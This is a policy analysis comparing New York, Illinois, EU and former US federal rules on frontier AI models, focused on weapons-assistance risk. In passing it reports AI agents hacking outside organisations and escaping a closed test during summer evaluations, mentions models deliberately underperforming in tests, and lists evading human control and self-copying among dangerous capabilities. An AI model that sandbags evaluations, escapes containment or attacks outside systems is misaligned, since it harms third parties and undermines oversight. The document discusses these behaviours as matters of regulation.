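Most of the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53. The framework covers the same ten topics, but New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter in court, because the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A page of generalities might satisfy California's law but not New York's, although a developer could write a detailed framework without making it strict.

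New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The law has no rule for which date governs if the two differ. A company could spend two weeks on an internal inquiry and argue that its 72 hours began when the inquiry ended. The state would have a stronger case for the earlier date, because the second trigger would otherwise have little effect. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

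In New York, a large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the state and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model gets a new owner.

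The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not let the state reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that qualifies as large. Filing does help with detection, because the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and officials and competitors can notice if a company is missing.

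The statements go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules, and no California agency has a comparable power under SB 53. The New York office could probably define terms such as "expert-level assistance". It may also consider new requirements for reporting or publishing information, so if countries agreed on a standard test for weapons uplift, the office might be able to make developers report their results.

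It is doubtful that the office could block the release of a model by rule, because it may make rules to implement the Act, and the Act no longer contains a release ban. Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that Hochul suggested the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The same doubt applies to that requirement, which would probably need a new statute.

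The office is still small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Only large frontier developers can be fined for violating the main duties. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one.

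New York's law is narrower than California's in two ways. First, it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. Few universities could afford a training run above 10^26 operations, so the exemption probably matters little today, but the chemical weapons treaty has no exception for scholars. Second, the Act has no whistleblower chapter, so an employee in New York who thinks the company is hiding a weapons risk would have to rely on other laws for protection.

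### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Illinois legislators passed their own version, SB 315, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's page *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses New York's scale of fines, whistleblower rules close to California's, and the same definition of catastrophic risk as both states. It adds an annual independent audit.

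Law firms disagree about when the duties begin. Wilson Sonsini says most begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as duties for 2027.

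The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect as a whole on 1 January 2027, under Section 99 of the enrolled text, the version that both houses sent to the governor. Only the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start later.

| Duty in Illinois | Start |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report when releasing a model | 1 January 2027 |
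| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later |

Wilson Sonsini is therefore right, but the staggered dates leave a gap. From 2027 a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. A company without one could argue that it has nothing to summarise. In practice, large developers should already have frameworks, because California has required them since January 2026.

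Illinois also tightened the reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours, as in New York, but the period always starts when they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal finding. Reports go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The Act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

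### What the auditor must check

Each year a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents falls outside this audit requirement because it is in section 15. The auditor would still look at how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, since that is one of the ten framework topics.

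The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No one on the audit team is required to know about pathogens, nerve agents or nuclear materials.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. This improves on the California and New York laws, which do not guarantee any outsider access to the full weapons results behind a published summary. But the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

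The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material departures from the Act and recommend improvements where possible. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Finally, it must disclose who took part in the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. The lead auditor signs the report.

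Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may still redact it on the same grounds as in California. The hired auditor may therefore learn more about a model's weapons risk than the officials who enforce the law.

A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, under section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's text. An unfavorable audit does not in itself carry a fine, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the company failed to follow its framework, which is a violation.

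### A compliance audit or a weapons test?

Lawyers describe the audit as covering either AI models or the developer's compliance. DLA Piper (2026) refers to third-party audits of AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* opens with a similar phrase, then explains that the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it an "annual compliance audit".

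The statute supports the second description. It requires an "independent audit of compliance", and the audit report doesn't have to include a finding on what a model can do. The auditor has a right of access to "materials", and the only examples the statute gives are documents. An auditor could complete the audit without asking the model any questions about toxins.

How much the audit reveals about weapons will depend on what the company's framework promises. If the company has promised to run a trial with novices before each release, and to hold back any model that gives them too much help, the auditor must check whether the trial took place and what the result was. A competent auditor would want the raw data and might ask to repeat part of the trial. If the company has promised only that senior staff will consider the evidence, the auditor need only confirm that they did, and the company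 could receive a clean report for a model that gives novices a lot of help.

An auditor might also have to examine a model's abilities to check the company's public statements. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a full audit of that section should cover what the company has told the public. An auditor can hardly judge a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons without looking at the tests behind it. But Illinois, like California, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor may stop once the tests look credible.

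### When a federal rule could take over

All three state laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with a federal rule. New York allows this only for incident reporting. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows it then meets the state's reporting duty. The developer's duties on frameworks and transparency reports still apply.

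Illinois goes further by treating a developer that follows a designated federal regime as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standards. To qualify, the federal regime must have equivalent rules on incident reporting and on detecting or reducing catastrophic risk, and it must also require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Morrison Foerster points out that California and New York have no such condition. A federal law that required only incident reports could therefore replace New York's reporting duty but would not qualify in Illinois.

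The federal audits would have to cover a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". This is broader in one respect than the state's own audit, which leaves out the reporting duty in section 15. It is also more relevant to weapons risk, because an auditor who reviews the company's risk assessment has more reason to ask whether the company ran a good test. But neither audit would require the auditor to test the model independently.

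## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a company's AI model and test it, a power that the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give to any state official. The Commission can also order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states without any national parliament having to pass its own version.

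The Act hardly mentions weapons. The detailed procedure for weapons risk is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. A government that cited the European rules as proof of compliance with a weapons-assistance ban would have to distinguish the legal requirements from companies' voluntary commitments.

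### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The market impact can come from foreseeable harm to public health or security.

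The European Commission's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can enter this category. One is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. By the usual estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens takes that much compute. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up above the threshold has the same four basic duties as Google.

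Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well before training starts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so the Commission may learn of a model before it exists. A developer may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

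The other way is for the Commission to designate a model whose abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The first criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The European Commission also lists test results, the number of users and access to tools. The Commission can therefore designate a small model with dangerous abilities, but only if it is general-purpose, so a program that only designs proteins would not qualify.

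The Commission can also move the compute threshold, and there are arguments for both lowering and raising it. Article 51 lists better algorithms as a reason for a change, and these would justify a lower threshold because they let a smaller training run produce the same abilities. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code worried that too many models would pass the current threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. They did not propose a specific higher threshold, but they wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

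That reading would make the Act less suitable for implementing a weapons-assistance ban, because a risk could stop counting as systemic once many models posed it. Suppose that in 2025 only the three best models could coach a novice through making a toxin, and that by 2028 fifty can. The developer of the fiftieth could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models and so is no longer systemic, even though the toxin is as deadly as before. The presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations would make this argument harder for developers of larger models. A treaty ban on helping people make weapons would still apply however many models could provide that help.

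### The four binding duties

Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, its release or its use
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
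- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of the four mentions weapons. The link to weapons comes from recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites it when giving the example of a model that lowers barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties of their own. Still, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that weapons risk falls outside Article 55. When enforcement began, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among the large-scale harms that developers must address.

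The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate is stronger than California's because it requires mitigation itself, while California requires a large developer to describe its approach to mitigation and then follow it. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, and a ban would have to.

### Market placement and military use

The Act's binding duties apply once a company places its model on the EU market, so a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris. If a company never offers its model in Europe, the Act does not usually apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

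According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company's internal use of a model still counts as placing it on the market if the company uses the model for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that finds that its new model can design pathogens and keeps the model for its own experiments may meet neither condition. The weapons treaties, by contrast, forbid developing a weapon whether or not anyone sells it.

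Article 2(3) of the Act also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a finished product, such as a chatbot, that runs on a model. Article 2(3) refers only to systems, while the research exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". On this wording, a company that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and an army keeps its duties for the model, even though the army's targeting software is exempt.

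The Act may not cover a model built solely for a defence ministry, because the company might never place it on the market in the ordinary sense and Article 2(3) preserves the member states' powers over national security. The Act therefore gives little assurance about governments' own weapons laboratories, which were the first concern of the weapons treaties.

### How the Code handles weapons risk

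The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, offers developers a way to meet the duties in Article 55 of the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a company that followed it broke the Act.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will manage systemic risks. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. Before releasing a model, the signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable.

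**Identification.** A signatory can decide whether most kinds of risk apply to its model, but it must identify four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 defines the CBRN risk as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use of weapons or related materials.

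Of all the frontier AI laws and their codes, this definition comes closest to the wording of a weapons-assistance ban. It covers every stage from design to use, while the scientists' 2024 red line covers only design. It includes both lowering barriers for novices and increasing the impact a trained group can have. It sets no minimum number of victims, unlike California's threshold of more than 50. Its weakness is the word "significantly", which the Code does not quantify.

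For each risk, the company also writes scenarios. One might describe a chemistry graduate with a rented workshop who uses the model to find a substitute for an ingredient that suppliers refuse to sell.

**Analysis.** The company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and what rival models can do. It then maps out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate", so different companies' estimates are hard to compare.

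The rules on testing are much more exact than anything in the US state laws. Methods must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Examples include trials of human uplift and stand-in tests for classified material. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenarios, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since they would learn little about a model's abilities if it refused to answer. The team needs expertise in the risk itself, and the Code treats a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as a sign of that expertise. It considers 20 business days suitable for most tests.

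**Acceptance.** The company compares the results with risk tiers, levels of danger that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For less familiar risks, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but for CBRN risks it must use tiers.

The comparison must include a safety margin. Suppose a company sets a tier at 25% of novices completing a sensitive laboratory task with the model's help, and 19% succeed in its trial. A determined attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did, and later improvements may make it more capable. If the company allows eight percentage points for these uncertainties, it must treat the result as 27%, which reaches the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so another company with the same result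 might allow three points and stay below the tier.

A company may still release a model that reaches a tier if it concludes that the safeguards the Framework describes for that tier make the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company distributes the model. Filters on a chatbot might meet these requirements, but they would do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

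### Who decides what is acceptable

Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a prohibition. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must act before it proceeds. It can add safeguards, restrict access, keep the model off the market or recall it, and must then repeat the assessment. Because the rule also applies during development, it covers a dangerous model before any customer has access to it.

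The company decides how much risk is acceptable. California's law has the same weakness, but the Code allows less vagueness. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers and a written justification of how those tiers keep the risk acceptable, so a Framework under which senior staff only weigh the evidence would fail it. Two signatories could still choose different tiers, but the Commission would see both justifications and could challenge the weaker one.

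A challenge would have to rest on the Act, however. A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 would break a promise, but the Commission would also need to show that it had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. That should not usually be difficult, because the company's own records would show that it considered the risk unacceptable. A breach would be much harder to prove if the company had set a lax tier in good faith and stayed below it.

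### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, so someone evaluating biological risk must know biology, whereas the annual auditor in Illinois does not need such knowledge.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, so a new frontier model will rarely qualify. The second applies when a company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then proceed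 without one, but must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty. Few people can competently test for weapons risk, so companies may use this exception often.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find.

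The results go into a Model Report, the risk file that each signatory gives to the AI Office. It must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the conditions under which it would stop being valid
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of the methods and scoring
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
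- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by the outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

An official with the right training can read the random samples to check whether the company's scoring was fair, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which could matter for nuclear tests that draw on classified American information. US developers can withhold much more from their published summaries, including trade secrets.

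The Model Report is a notification, so a company must deliver it by the time it releases the model but need not wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the justification comes at once. European customers could therefore have a model for three weeks before officials see its test results. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one in less than a month.

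### Reporting incidents

The Act has no fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents with these models, but the Code sets four.

| Result of the incident | Days until the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 |

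The reporting period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. If a chatbot helped someone release a nerve agent that killed commuters, its developer would have 10 days to report it. New York allows only 72 hours, and both New York and California allow only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. But the Code requires much more information. The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and the final report must analyze the causes and the inputs that led to the model's answers.

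California's law usually requires no report if the police arrest a user who has a working method for making a nerve agent but has not yet attacked anyone. The Code calls this a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, and none of the four deadlines applies. But if the near miss undermines the company's justification for releasing the model, the company must revise the Model Report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the AI Office. The Commission would probably learn of the case, but perhaps not soon enough to warn anyone.

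### Who has signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers weapons. Meta has not signed.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same four duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not specify. Meta could submit its own safety framework and test results and argue that they are as good as the Code's measures. It has made no commitment under the Code to define measurable CBRN tiers, hire outside evaluators or hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. According to the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information,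 and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Signatories may also switch to another method of compliance later. A government using the Code in its implementing law would have to make the relevant commitments compulsory. Article 55 offers one route, because developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply, a benefit the Code does not provide. If states agreed on an international test for weapons uplift, the EU could write it into the standard, though a developer could still show compliance by other means.

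### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can obtain access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

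The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that refuses to provide information or access. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times the highest penalty for a single violation in California. The fine is not criminal, so member states would have to provide any criminal penalties that a ban required.

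The Commission's ability to use these powers depends on its staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

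### How the Commission has used them

So far the Commission has relied on asking developers questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers informal technical talks with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk.

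During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies questions about the hacking. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

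Bloomberg's sources say the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies. No fine, recall or compulsory model evaluation has followed, and the inquiries do not concern weapons assistance.

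They could still settle whether the Act covers incidents during testing, which matters for weapons. Both hacks happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them because the research exclusion may apply. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives that view some support, since Article 55 includes risks from a model's development and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Commission would have to stretch "real-world conditions" to cover an agent that escaped from a closed test.

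If the companies win the argument, the Act will offer little protection against an unreleased model that helps someone inside a laboratory make a weapon. The Code's rule on development would remain, but only as a promise by its signatories. If the Commission wins, the Act's binding duties could apply when developers first discover dangerous abilities, which is when a weapons-assistance ban would be most useful.

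### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the Act also bans some uses of AI outright. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, and systems that score people unfairly on their behaviour. It also prohibits several uses of biometric data, such as building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, which is more than double the maximum fine for failing to control a systemic risk.

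The Act's list of prohibited practices does not include weapons assistance. If a company's model explains how to culture a pathogen, the company has broken the Act only if the Commission can show that it failed to assess, mitigate or report the risk properly. By contrast, marketing a system for inferring employees' emotions at work is generally prohibited, whatever the company's risk assessment concluded.

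The list of banned practices in Article 5 can be extended. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, just over a year after the proposal. The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changes, so a ban on weapons assistance could be proposed as part of that review. The Commission could not add the ban alone, because an amendment to Article 5 needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

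## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what remains of it?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its federal reporting rules for powerful AI models dealt with weapons more directly than the state laws that came later. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An executive order is a President's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the executive power over them.

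### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order's main duties concerned dual-use foundation models. "Dual-use" is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 3(k), printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model belonged to this category if:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data
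- it had at least tens of billions of parameters
- it could work in a wide range of contexts
- it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two were automated hacking and evading human control.

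This definition was based on uplift, meaning whether a model made weapons more accessible to people without training, whereas California's test is whether the help is "expert-level." The order's definition set no minimum number of victims and did not quantify "substantially." It did not mention help that lets a trained group build a deadlier weapon, but it could have covered such help because the three tasks it listed were only examples.

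A model met section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model even if its developer released it with safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent would still have counted as dual-use, although the public chatbot built on it refused almost every such request. This makes sense for a reporting rule, because users get past filters and thieves can steal model weights. But a ban using the same definition would be far too strict, because a developer could not keep such a model even for its own safety research, however good its safeguards. A weapons-assistance ban that borrowed the definition would need a second test for whether the safeguards are good enough.

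### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
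- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The government would therefore have learned about a model before or during its training. Under SB 53, developers provide most of the required information when they release a model.

The red-teaming reports were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had 270 days to produce it. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing" they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. They also had to report tests of a model's ability to hack, influence events or copy itself. The definition included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but this interim list did not.

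A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. NIST's guidance might have solved this problem, but only if Commerce had made the tests compulsory. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that SB 53 has the same problem with its summaries on internal use.

Commerce also had to define which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA and protein sequences), the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Neither the three state laws nor the EU AI Act has a separate threshold for biology.

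The lower threshold applied to "any model", but the reporting duty applied to companies with potential dual-use foundation models, which section 3(k) defined as having broad uses and tens of billions of parameters. Many biological models are smaller and do one kind of job, so their developers could have argued that they had nothing to report.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim rule covered clusters in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would take about 29 days. Officials who knew where these clusters were could ask the owners what they were training, even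 if no developer had reported a training run.

This check would not have worked for biological models, because a cluster with a hundredth of the capacity that triggered reporting could perform 10^23 operations in about 28 hours.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. This part of the order did not cover weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* shows that it rested on a separate legal basis, a declared national emergency over cyberattacks.

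### A power meant for defence production

The order required the reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industries important to national defence and demand information from them. The order described the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Under the Act, anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the prison sentence is a more serious threat, and the three state laws have no criminal penalties for breaches of their main duties.

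The Defense Production Act was much better suited to requiring information about AI models than to forbidding their release. A company might have argued in court that safety testing has little to do with the supply of goods for defence. To defend a requirement for information, the government could reasonably have answered that the armed forces use these models and need to know whether they are reliable.

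The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the reports to the bureau's existing industry surveys. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, trace the rule to the Defense Production Act and describe it as carrying out one of the order's several mandates.

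The proposal would have required "covered U.S. persons" to report every quarter (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). They would have had to notify the bureau of models above 10^26 operations and of large clusters, including plans for the next six months (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*). The questions could have covered anything about a model's safety that raised national security concerns, including red-teaming results for dangerous capabilities (WorldECR, *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities*, 2024).

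The proposal was narrower than the interim rules. It raised the network speed threshold for reportable clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left out the lower threshold for biological models. If finalised unchanged, it would have ended the only reporting duty aimed at specialised biological tools.

BIS never finished the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel reports under the interim duty, and BIS later mentioned a pilot survey that year. The government has not published the answers, so outsiders can't tell how many companies replied or whether any of them handed over results on biological weapons.

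### Studies of weapons risk and checks on DNA orders

Section 4.4 of the order addressed CBRN threats, particularly biological weapons, and assigned almost all the work to government agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, with help from the Energy Department, AI companies and outside evaluators. Its report to the President had to identify the types of model that might pose CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate their training, release or use. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

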